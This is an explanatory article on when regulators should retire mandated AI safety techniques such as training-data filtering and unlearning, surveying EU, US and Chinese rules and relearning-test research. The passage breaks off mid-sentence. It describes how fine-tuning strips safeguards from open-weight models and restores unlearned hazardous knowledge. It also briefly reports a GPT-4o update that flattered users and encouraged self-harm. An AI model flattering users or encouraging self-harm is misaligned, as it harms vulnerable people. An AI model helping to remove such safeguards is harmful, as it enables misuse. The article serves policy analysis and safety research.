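# Retiring mandated AI safety techniques once research shows they fail

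## What is a mandated safety technique, and how can one fail?

A mandated safety technique is a specific method that a law, code of practice or technical standard requires AI developers to use to make their systems less dangerous. A rule might require a developer to remove certain virology papers from the training data, or to run a particular procedure that makes a finished model worse at answering questions about nerve agents. Such a rule is based on the claim that the method works, and it can stay in force after research shows that the method doesn't. Developers then keep paying for a safeguard that protects nobody, and regulators still count it as protection. Few binding AI rules may yet name a technique this specifically, so much of the problem concerns rules that legislators and standards bodies have still to write. Cryptography has had the same problem for decades, and the US standards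 agency NIST has a working procedure for retiring broken methods.

### Open-weight models

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. People often call these models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

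Some safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published. The developer of a closed model can filter questions and answers, and staff can close the accounts of people who misuse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can simply switch such filters off. That leaves only the protection trained into the weights, which downloaders can also change, usually by fine-tuning, meaning further training on a fairly small set of chosen examples. According to Tse and colleagues, a handful of harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Most attackers will not need to know how to remove them, because one competent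 team can do it and republish the altered model for everyone else.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take a release back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version excessively flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

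A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to survive retraining by strangers for as long as copies circulate. With enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim, as Casper and colleagues put it, is to make harmful retraining sufficiently onerous. It is unclear whether anyone can. Running thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a model that resists that many steps may not be well protected.

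### Data filtering and unlearning

Developers have two main ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights. They can exclude it from the training data or try to remove it after training.

Data filtering is the first of these. The developer picks a subject, runs search terms or an automatic classifier over the training documents, removes whatever they flag, and trains the model on the rest. The reasoning is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase in which they process trillions of words and word fragments, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. One filtering pipeline that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed material it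 should have caught, and then have to start again. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies, such as a textbook chapter pasted into the prompt.

Unlearning works on a model that already has the knowledge. Much of the early interest came from privacy law: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and retraining a whole model for each request would be absurdly expensive. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the methods, define the goal by comparison with an ideal model that a developer has retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. If *p\** stands for the ideal model's outputs and *p*ᵤ for those of the unlearned model, the task is to make the distance *D*(*p*ᵤ, *p\**) as small as possible. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Ordinary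 training adjusts the weights to make the text in the data more probable; gradient ascent adjusts them to make the unwanted text less probable. Left to itself this tends to wreck the model, so developers usually minimise a sum of two terms,

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λL*(retain),

where the second term penalises damage to material the model should keep and *λ* sets how heavily that damage counts. Another well-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), intervenes inside the model. It pushes the internal signals that hazardous text sets off towards a fixed random direction, and holds the signals for harmless text where they were.

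### Suppression and removal

After either method, a model may fail an exam on the hazardous subject, but this does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model or only suppress it. After removal, the knowledge is absent, and restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A model with suppressed knowledge no longer shows it, but its parameters still hold it and somebody can bring it back with little effort. Similarly, two adults might both fail a Portuguese vocabulary test, one because she never studied the language and the other because she hasn't used it since she was ten. If they take the same evening class, the childhood speaker will probably be holding conversations within a few weeks, while the beginner is still learning greetings. Researchers can check for suppressed knowledge with a relearning test, in which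 they retrain an unlearned model a little and measure how much of the lost knowledge returns.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains to policymakers why removal is hard. Unlike a database, a model has no row marked "nerve agents" that an engineer could delete. The paper uses "removal" to mean deleting documents from the training set and training a new model. But a capability such as synthesising a toxic molecule is not contained in any one document, so the new model may still acquire it from those that remain. It may likewise produce a particular phone number even after the developer has deleted every document that contained it.

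This is why the definition above is based on how hard the behaviour is to recover, not on which documents went into training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They construct a model that holds no information about the target, in the statistical sense, and still recovers the behaviour in a single training step. Their example is artificial, but it shows that a lack of information does not guarantee slow recovery.

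Ren and colleagues think suppression is good enough for many commercial products, where users see only the outputs and the developer wants the model to stop reciting somebody's private data. It is a much weaker guarantee for an open-weight model, because anyone with a motive to bring the knowledge back is free to retrain the model.

### Naming the technique or naming the result

Regulators debated how to write such rules long before AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US officials and academics, distinguishes a design standard, which specifies exactly how to comply, from a performance standard, which specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the firm. Mandated techniques are design standards. The alternative for AI is a performance test, which requires a result under a stated test, whatever method produced it. A mandated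 technique might read "remove all documents on enhancing pathogens from the pretraining data". A performance test for the same danger might read "after 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on virology texts, the model shall score no higher than a model that never saw the subject".

Performance standards can be loose or tight. In the workshop's example, a loose rule requires a railway operator to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one requires the operator to keep it at least three feet from the track. Much AI policy language is loose. "Appropriate safeguards against misuse", for example, names neither a technique nor a test, so it cannot go out of date when research shows that one fails, but it also gives a developer very little to comply with.

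Official US policy favours rules that set goals over rules that prescribe methods. A presidential order from the 1990s tells agencies to "specify performance objectives" where feasible instead of the manner of compliance, and the instruction remains in the current text, *EO12866 amended by EO14215*. The White House budget office, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, argues that this lets firms find the cheapest way to reach the goal. Many rules still prescribe the method, and the 2002 workshop heard good reasons for this. An inspector can work through a checklist, and a small firm may prefer an instruction to the expense of working out its own solution. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a similar case for AI, crediting technology-specific rules with clear standards for compliance and enforcement,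 and with letting regulators act before anyone deploys a harmful system.

The other reason is that performance standards work well where an inspector can measure the outcome directly, as with smoke from a chimney, but nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. For rare disasters, the regulator has to rely on predictions. Some participants in the workshop thought design standards might be the better choice where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. The risk from AI misuse is high, but researchers dispute whether filtering or unlearning is known to work.

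A rule that names a technique stays tied to what was known when the rule was drafted. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) speaks of "freezing early assumptions into law", and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) recommends building revisable parts into AI regulation from the outset for the same reason. Several of the workshop's participants also called prescriptive rules a fig leaf, because nobody has to ask how much safety the prescribed method provides. For example, a developer could fully comply with a rule on unlearning and still publish a model whose removed capabilities a hobbyist can restore in an afternoon.

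Performance tests can also become outdated, so a regulator who chooses one still needs a way to retire it. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese (2017) urges governments to study the pitfalls of such standards as closely as their promise. In AI, one pitfall is that a test of resistance to retraining has to specify the retraining, but an attacker can do something else. Tse and colleagues warn that current evaluation methods can already mislead reviewers into treating safeguards as more durable than they are.

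### Three kinds of failure

"This technique has failed" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses from a regulator.

The technique may be unsound, meaning that it never did what its proponents claimed. Unlearning is the obvious candidate. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and related methods, which were designed to remove knowledge from a model, behave in practice as if they only suppress it. In a case like this, the original evaluation usually measured the wrong thing. For example, evaluators may have questioned the model without retraining it. The regulator then also has reason to doubt any other technique that passed the same evaluation.

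A technique may also be broken, meaning that it held up against known attacks until somebody found a better one. In AI, broken techniques are hard to tell apart from unsound ones, because so many defences fail as soon as an outsider tests them. Developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples, while Casper and colleagues put the best result under independent attack at several hundred steps. Whether the attack was new or the developer had just not tried it hardly matters for retirement, because in both cases the technique is credited under the rule with protection that it does not give.

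A superseded technique still works, but a rival is cheaper, stronger or less damaging to the model's useful abilities. The regulator should let developers use the rival, and perhaps expect it in new models at the next revision. Banning the old technique would not improve safety and would penalise developers who chose a sound method in good faith.

So regulators should retire unsound and broken techniques but need not retire superseded ones. Retirement here means that the technique no longer counts as compliance. It need not mean a ban, because a weak safeguard may still stop careless or unskilled users, and keeping it as an extra layer does no harm. How fast to retire a broken technique is harder to judge. It depends on how many resources the attack takes and whether anything better is ready, since withdrawing the only approved method leaves the regulator to choose between unprotected releases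 and no releases. A technique may also fail for only one use. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as suggesting that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out toxic language, which would justify retiring filtering for toxic language and keeping it for scientific fields.

Retiring a failed technique protects only future releases of open-weight models, because every copy already in circulation keeps the failed safeguard. Delay therefore does more harm than it would for a product its maker can patch.

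### Why cryptography is the usual model

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, these standards take effect when the Secretary of Commerce approves them. They apply to federal computer systems outside national security. According to NIST's *FIPS General Information*, agencies have no statutory power to waive the mandatory standards. Many private companies follow FIPS voluntarily.

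Several of these standards mandate a specific technique. FIPS 197, for example, names a single encryption algorithm, AES, and specifies every operation in it. Cryptographers have good reason to standardize particular algorithms. No test can show that a cipher will never be broken by a better attack, so the best available evidence of its security is that many capable people have tried to break the published algorithm and failed. Approval is therefore always provisional. NIST has withdrawn algorithms it once required, including AES's predecessor, DES, and its 2016 document on procedures for cryptographic standards, NISTIR 7977, includes a chapter on their life cycle.

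An attacker who has downloaded a model, like one who has copied an encrypted message, can work on it in private for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer released the model.

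## Which current AI rules name filtering or unlearning?

Few binding AI rules name filtering or unlearning. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States and China appears to require unlearning. Only a Chinese standard spells out how developers should filter training data, and it mostly targets illegal or politically unwelcome content. The EU's code of practice lists filtering as one example of a safeguard. US state laws require developers to publish what they do but let them choose the technique. Regulators therefore have little to retire so far, but most of these texts already provide for some kind of review, and they differ widely in what gets reviewed and by whom.

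### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its chapter on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

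The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act. According to its *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign the Code has to show compliance in some other way, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code's wording therefore matters even to companies that do not sign it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

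In Measure 5.1, signatories commit to "appropriate" safety mitigations. The first of its eight examples is "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and holding back the weights at first. Unlearning is not on the list, but a developer could probably include it under the item on changing a model's behaviour or the last item, which covers other emerging mitigations.

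The item's example of filtering is removing data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written-out reasoning that does not reflect how a model really reached its answer. Removing virology papers would also fit the words "filtering training data", but the item doesn't mention hazardous knowledge.

A signatory could comply without using any of the eight examples, but its mitigations must meet the condition that precedes them and be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get round a model's refusals) as examples of such pressure. The glossary makes the condition stricter, because it defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, and robustness comes straight after that word. Signatories must also take into account how they release the model. On this reading, a signatory that relies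 on unlearning for an open-weight model has to consider that strangers may retrain it. If a short run of fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge, the signatory would struggle to defend the technique as appropriate, even if it appears on a list.

So Measure 5.1 is a loose performance standard. An appendix requires signatories to test their mitigations, including against fine-tuning attacks, and to consider how likely these are to become more or less effective. Their evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. But the Code doesn't set a number of fine-tuning steps, a budget for the attacker or a score that the model must stay below. Two developers could put very different effort into testing the same technique and both report that it withstood the attacks.

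The drafters were more exact about theft of the weights. The glossary describes a typical outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The cybersecurity appendix names techniques, including multi-factor authentication and encryption with at least 256-bit security, but lets signatories substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights. The drafters gave no comparable description of someone who downloads the weights and retrains them.

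### "At least the state of the art"

The Code's wording is also meant to keep up with research. An opening recital states that in many cases signatories will need "at least the state of the art", unless something less advanced is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Once a better method than today's unlearning is established, today's unlearning will no longer be state of the art, and nobody will have to amend the text.

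The Code does not assign anyone to announce what the state of the art is, so in practice a developer can keep using a weak technique until the AI Office objects. The definition of "appropriate" also allows best practice, which the glossary bases on what providers of advanced models accept as best at the time. A technique could therefore still count as appropriate because the companies using it accept it as best.

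Another problem is that the best available technique may still not work. If retraining defeats every known form of unlearning, the least bad of them still counts as "state of the art", so only the robustness condition can exclude it. However, signatories must record why they chose a particular practice and show that record to the AI Office on request, so an official who doubts a technique at least has a written argument to examine.

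### Reviewing the safeguards and reviewing the Code

Every signatory writes a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Under Measure 1.3, it must assess the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One listed ground is that mitigations have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". A published attack on a technique the signatory relies on seems to qualify. The signatory must then make any needed update without undue delay, record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

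The Code requires more frequent updates to reports on individual models. A signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. Each report must set out the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. A developer could write that its case fails if an outside team restores the filtered knowledge for less than $10,000. That would be close to a retirement trigger, but each developer writes its own conditions and has a strong incentive to make them hard to meet.

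One provision lets a developer skip part of the assessment for a model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". If the earlier model loses that status, perhaps because its safeguards turned out to be weak, the developer has six months to find another reference model or treat the newer model as subject to the whole Code.

Updating the Code itself is slower. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on review and adaptation. The final chapter has no such appendix, and the chairs and vice-chairs gave their advice in an accompanying statement instead. They asked for regular updates, such as every two years, so that providers could plan. They also wanted to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but "only in very rare and exceptional cases". Between updates,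 the AI Office would issue guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

In the same statement, the chairs said the Office's staff were exceptional but few and always on urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. This gap bears directly on failed techniques, and the chairs recommended a foresight unit to fill it. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the Office to risks, but outside experts are a poor substitute for staff who follow the research every week.

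The European Commission accepted part of the chairs' advice. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years and may suggest a simpler procedure for changing it. The Commission's FAQ mentions no emergency procedure. According to the FAQ, the Office will share any new text with signatories and invite them to sign it, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Even a fast update would therefore apply only to the companies that agreed to it, although the AI Act would still bind the others.

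There is no sign that the Commission revised the Code in 2026. Its Q&A page, last updated on 20 July, describes updates as still to come. A meeting of signatories on 17 July, summarised in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, was about implementing the existing measures. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted one of the commitments under its 2025 numbering. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the Code fully. The first two-yearly review is due by July 2027, counting from the Code's publication.

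### State laws in the US

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, names neither filtering nor unlearning. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they approach mitigating catastrophic risk and using outsiders to assess whether the mitigations work. An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

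The law also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework says it will unlearn hazardous virology from every model before release, unlearning becomes a mandated technique for that company, though one it chose. The company can drop the technique fairly easily by changing the framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

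The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would probably protect a developer that believed the published evidence for unlearning. The protection should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, which gives companies some reason to stop describing suppressed knowledge as removed.

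Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology will consider recent evidence each year and recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. No state body has a similar duty to check whether the safeguards in the published frameworks still work.

As codified, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not appear to prescribe a technique. Its sections cover matters such as transparency, reporting and disclosure, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a more distinctive original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. An analysis by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), finds that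 the amended law closely tracks California's, with additions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight.

New York's RAISE Act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a power to consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office might be able to make developers publish the results of relearning tests without a new statute. Its power to order them to filter their data is much more doubtful.

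### Federal proposals and guidance

A bill in Congress would go further than either state. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, focuses on a result, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation that leaves a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Private organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess whether the very largest developers achieve this. The bill's sections on rulemaking and on developers' frameworks name no safety technique.

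The bill does provide for retiring testing methods. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use and explain how it will keep them up to date. The department would have to revoke the licence if it found that technological change had made those methods obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. For example, an assessor that approves unlearned models after only asking them questions could lose its licence once relearning tests show that such questioning misses suppressed knowledge.

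This approach is sensible because an unsound evaluation can let through many unsound techniques, but it is also rather blunt because it threatens the whole organisation when only one of its methods may be out of date. The bill also includes gentler reviews, in which the department would re-examine its minimum requirements for developers' frameworks at least once a year and the size thresholds that determine who is covered at least every two years. The bill lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can call for a new risk assessment, while none of the state laws' main duties single out publishing weights.

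NIST has also produced voluntary guidance on misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST issued as a draft in July 2024 and again in January 2025, is organised around objectives such as measuring the risk of misuse before release. An appendix lists examples of specific safeguards, including leaving hazardous material out of the training data. The guidance has no formal withdrawal procedure like the one NIST uses for cryptographic algorithms.

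The federal government also runs a voluntary safety review of AI models, but little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to take part may face export controls or some other intervention. He also reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it misses the releases for which filtering and unlearning matter most.

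One argument for leaving open-weight models out is that users can strip their safeguards within minutes, so a review would approve a version that no attacker will use. MacCarthy answers that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models, but this reply is weak because a closed model has other protections that its developer still controls. A better answer is that reviewers could retrain the model to remove its safeguards before testing it, and so learn something about the version that attackers will have. MacCarthy would also ban models that fail and enforce this through the platforms that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, but accepts that companies outside US jurisdiction would need international agreements.

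### China's standard for generative AI services

China comes closest to mandating a technique. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. The standard developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Under that document, providers should sample a source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They should check again after collection, then filter the data with keywords, classifiers and manual inspection.

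The 2024 document also sets pass marks for training data. Human inspectors check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The national standard broadly keeps this approach.

These numbers measure the training data, not what the model learns from it. In a collection of one billion documents, a 98% pass rate allows 20 million bad ones. That may be tolerable for insults or political slogans, which a provider can also block when the model answers. But the pass rate is very weak evidence of whether a model has learned enough virology to be dangerous. The listed risks mainly concern prohibited content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a developer could meet every threshold without removing any legitimate papers on enhancing pathogens.

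The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard supplies the criteria for that assessment. This makes filtering close to compulsory for those services. Chinese law requires the responsible bodies to review standards periodically, normally at least every five years, which is a long time in AI. This schedule applies to standards in general and does not depend on what research finds about filtering.

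| Rule | Technique named | Force | Review provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Filtering, as a listed example; no mention of unlearning | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act | Developers assess frameworks at least every 12 months; AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years |
| California SB 53 | No mention | Binding duty to publish a framework and follow it | Developers review frameworks yearly; the state reviews definitions yearly |
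| New York RAISE Act | None apparent | Binding from 1 January 2027 | A new state office can make rules |
| FRONTIER Act | None in the sections on rulemaking and frameworks | Bill; no force unless enacted | Yearly review of framework requirements; assessors with obsolete methods lose their licences |
| NIST guidance on misuse risk | Filtering, as a listed example | Voluntary draft guidance | Successive public drafts; no formal retirement procedure |
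| Federal voluntary review | None made public | Voluntary, with reported pressure to take part; apparently omits open-weight models | None made public |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Filtering, with numerical thresholds | Recommended standard; close to binding for services that must register | General review of standards, normally within five years |

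## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only suppress it?

Common unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. When researchers retrain a model after unlearning, the forgotten knowledge usually returns, often almost completely. A few methods from 2025 and 2026 held up much better in their inventors' tests, but no independent team seems to have published a retest.

### How a model can stop answering without forgetting

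As Ren and colleagues explain, gradient ascent in effect trains a model to answer badly whenever the unwanted material comes up. The model can do this by learning to recognise the material, which requires keeping some trace of it.

Some experiments suggest that unlearning only suppresses knowledge. One team, whose work the survey describes, compared an unlearned model's internal signals on questions about material it had unlearned, material it was supposed to keep, and material it had never seen. If the model had really forgotten the unlearned material, the signals for those questions should have resembled the signals for the never-seen material. Instead, they formed a separate cluster, far from the other two. When the team put an unlearned question next to an ordinary one in the same prompt, the model also got worse at the ordinary question.

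Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler relative of gradient ascent. It comes from preference training, in which developers show a model better and worse answers so that it learns to favour the better ones. NPO uses only the worse ones, namely the unwanted text. For each piece of that text, the developer minimises

*L* = −(2/*β*) log *σ*(−*β* log *r*).

Here *r* is the probability that the current model gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The function *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how soon the updates shrink. Differentiating shows that each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2*r*^*β*/(1 + *r*^*β*). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1. With *β* = 1, the multiplier has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less probable, so training has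 almost stopped. This is why NPO does less damage to the rest of the model than gradient ascent. But training stops because the text has become improbable, and that can happen while the knowledge behind it is still there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO also tends to leave the weights at a point where the unlearning holds only within a narrow range, so a small amount of later training can undo it.

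Ren and colleagues class RMU, which redirects the model's internal signals, as designed to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe it as flooding those signals with noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge. They also tried a variant that pushes the signals in a direction associated with truthful answers instead of a random one. They measured the effect with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. One model's score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as with a random direction (25.6%), and the model also did better on a separate test of truthfulness. This suggests that RMU works by pushing the signals far from where they were and that the direction matters little, so a developer can use it without locating the knowledge.

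Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the hidden knowledge inside the model. They estimated how much each neuron (a single number in the model's internal signals) contributes to a forgotten answer:

*A* = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*,

where *h* is the neuron's activity and ∂*P*/∂*h* is how much the probability of the answer changes when that activity changes slightly. A positive *A* means that the neuron pushes the model towards the answer, and a negative *A* that it pushes the model away. If unlearning removed knowledge, the positive contributions should shrink. For most of the methods they tested, the negative contributions grew by more than the positive ones shrank. Many of the neurons that supported the answer were still doing so, while others had learned to counteract them. Later training that disturbs the second group can let the answer through again.

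An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests that no amount of questioning would be enough to detect suppressed knowledge in a model. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. This nearly met the formal goal of unlearning, which is to match the outputs of a model that never saw the data. Yet when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the model had to give up multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

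### How a relearning test works

A high score on a relearning test doesn't show that the knowledge survived unlearning if researchers retrained the model on the same facts they tested, because the retraining may have taught it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights by splitting the facts into two groups. They made the model unlearn both groups, retrained it on the first, and tested it on the second. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another. For example, knowing the year of one historical event helps very little in guessing the year of an unrelated one. If retraining on the first group brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

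The test also needs a control model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger made up names, gave them random birth years, and retrained a model that had never seen these birthdays on some of them. Its score on the rest never exceeded 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Retraining by itself therefore added little, and a much higher score from an unlearned model would have to come from knowledge it had before retraining.

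The researchers also checked for the opposite error by hiding knowledge in a model to see whether the test would detect it. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, leaving the layers that had learned the facts untouched. The model's score fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

A convenient way to summarise such results is the recovered share,

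*R* = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning).

In an invented example, a model scores 65% on an exam, unlearning lowers its score to 27%, and retraining on separate facts raises it to 60%. *R* is then 33/38, so retraining has undone about 87% of what unlearning achieved. For the birthdays that Deeb and Roger hid on purpose, *R* is 48/63, or about 76%.

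Retraining also makes a model more familiar with the exam, so an *R* slightly above zero does not show that any knowledge came back. Suppose that in the invented example a never-taught model reaches 31% after the same retraining. An unlearned model that also reaches 31% would have an *R* of 4/38, about 0.11, without recovering any knowledge. *R* can also exceed 1, because the formula compares a retrained model with an original that was not retrained.

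Deeb and Roger's percentages aren't comparable with *R*. They retrain both models the same way, then divide the unlearned model's score by the original model's, without subtracting the score expected from guessing. If the original model scores 65%, an unlearned model that retains none of the knowledge and gets 25% by guessing still has a "recovery rate" of 38%.

An attack can also be too strong to test whether unlearning removed knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe one that adjusts the numerical form of a prompt until the model gives the desired answer. It can make a model produce facts it never learned, so its success doesn't show that the knowledge was still there after unlearning.

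A high *R* is good evidence of suppression, but a low *R* is weaker evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. They also note that their test doesn't cover skills such as programming, because skills don't divide easily into unrelated facts. Much of what regulators worry about, such as the ability to plan an attack, is probably closer to a skill. Lee and colleagues could test skills because they had trained an English-only model for comparison, which was practical because their models were tiny. Few developers would train a second large model as a control.

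### What relearning tests have found

Deeb and Roger applied their test to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. The researchers used historical dates, general exam questions and WMDP questions, all covering facts the model had learned in pretraining. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the score that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining recovered the dates.

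The results were different for the made-up birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. The accuracy behind that rate can't have been above 35% either, which is close to the accuracy of the model that was never taught them. So the two methods may really have removed most of those facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The popular TOFU benchmark first teaches a model invented facts about fictional writers, then checks whether unlearning removes them. Benchmarks of this kind probably make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, which is where a model would learn most of its virology.

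Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another early method and found that retraining on data unrelated to the forgotten subject could restore almost all of the original performance. A company that downloads an unlearned model and adapts it for customer service could therefore undo the safeguard without meaning to. In the same tests, simply rephrasing the questions, or putting a few worked examples in front of them, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

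Yang and colleagues tested for this kind of accident using facts about celebrities and two 3-billion-parameter models. They applied each unlearning method until the model got none of the forgotten questions right, then trained it on ordinary examples of following instructions. After this training, across the six existing methods they tried, one model answered 14% to 33% of the forgotten questions correctly, and the other answered 18% to 64%. When they retrained on a small share of the forgotten facts instead, the rest mostly came back more strongly.

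Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the split-facts test on a newer Llama model. The scores in the two papers give these values of *R*, using the harsher of Yang and colleagues' two tests with celebrity facts:

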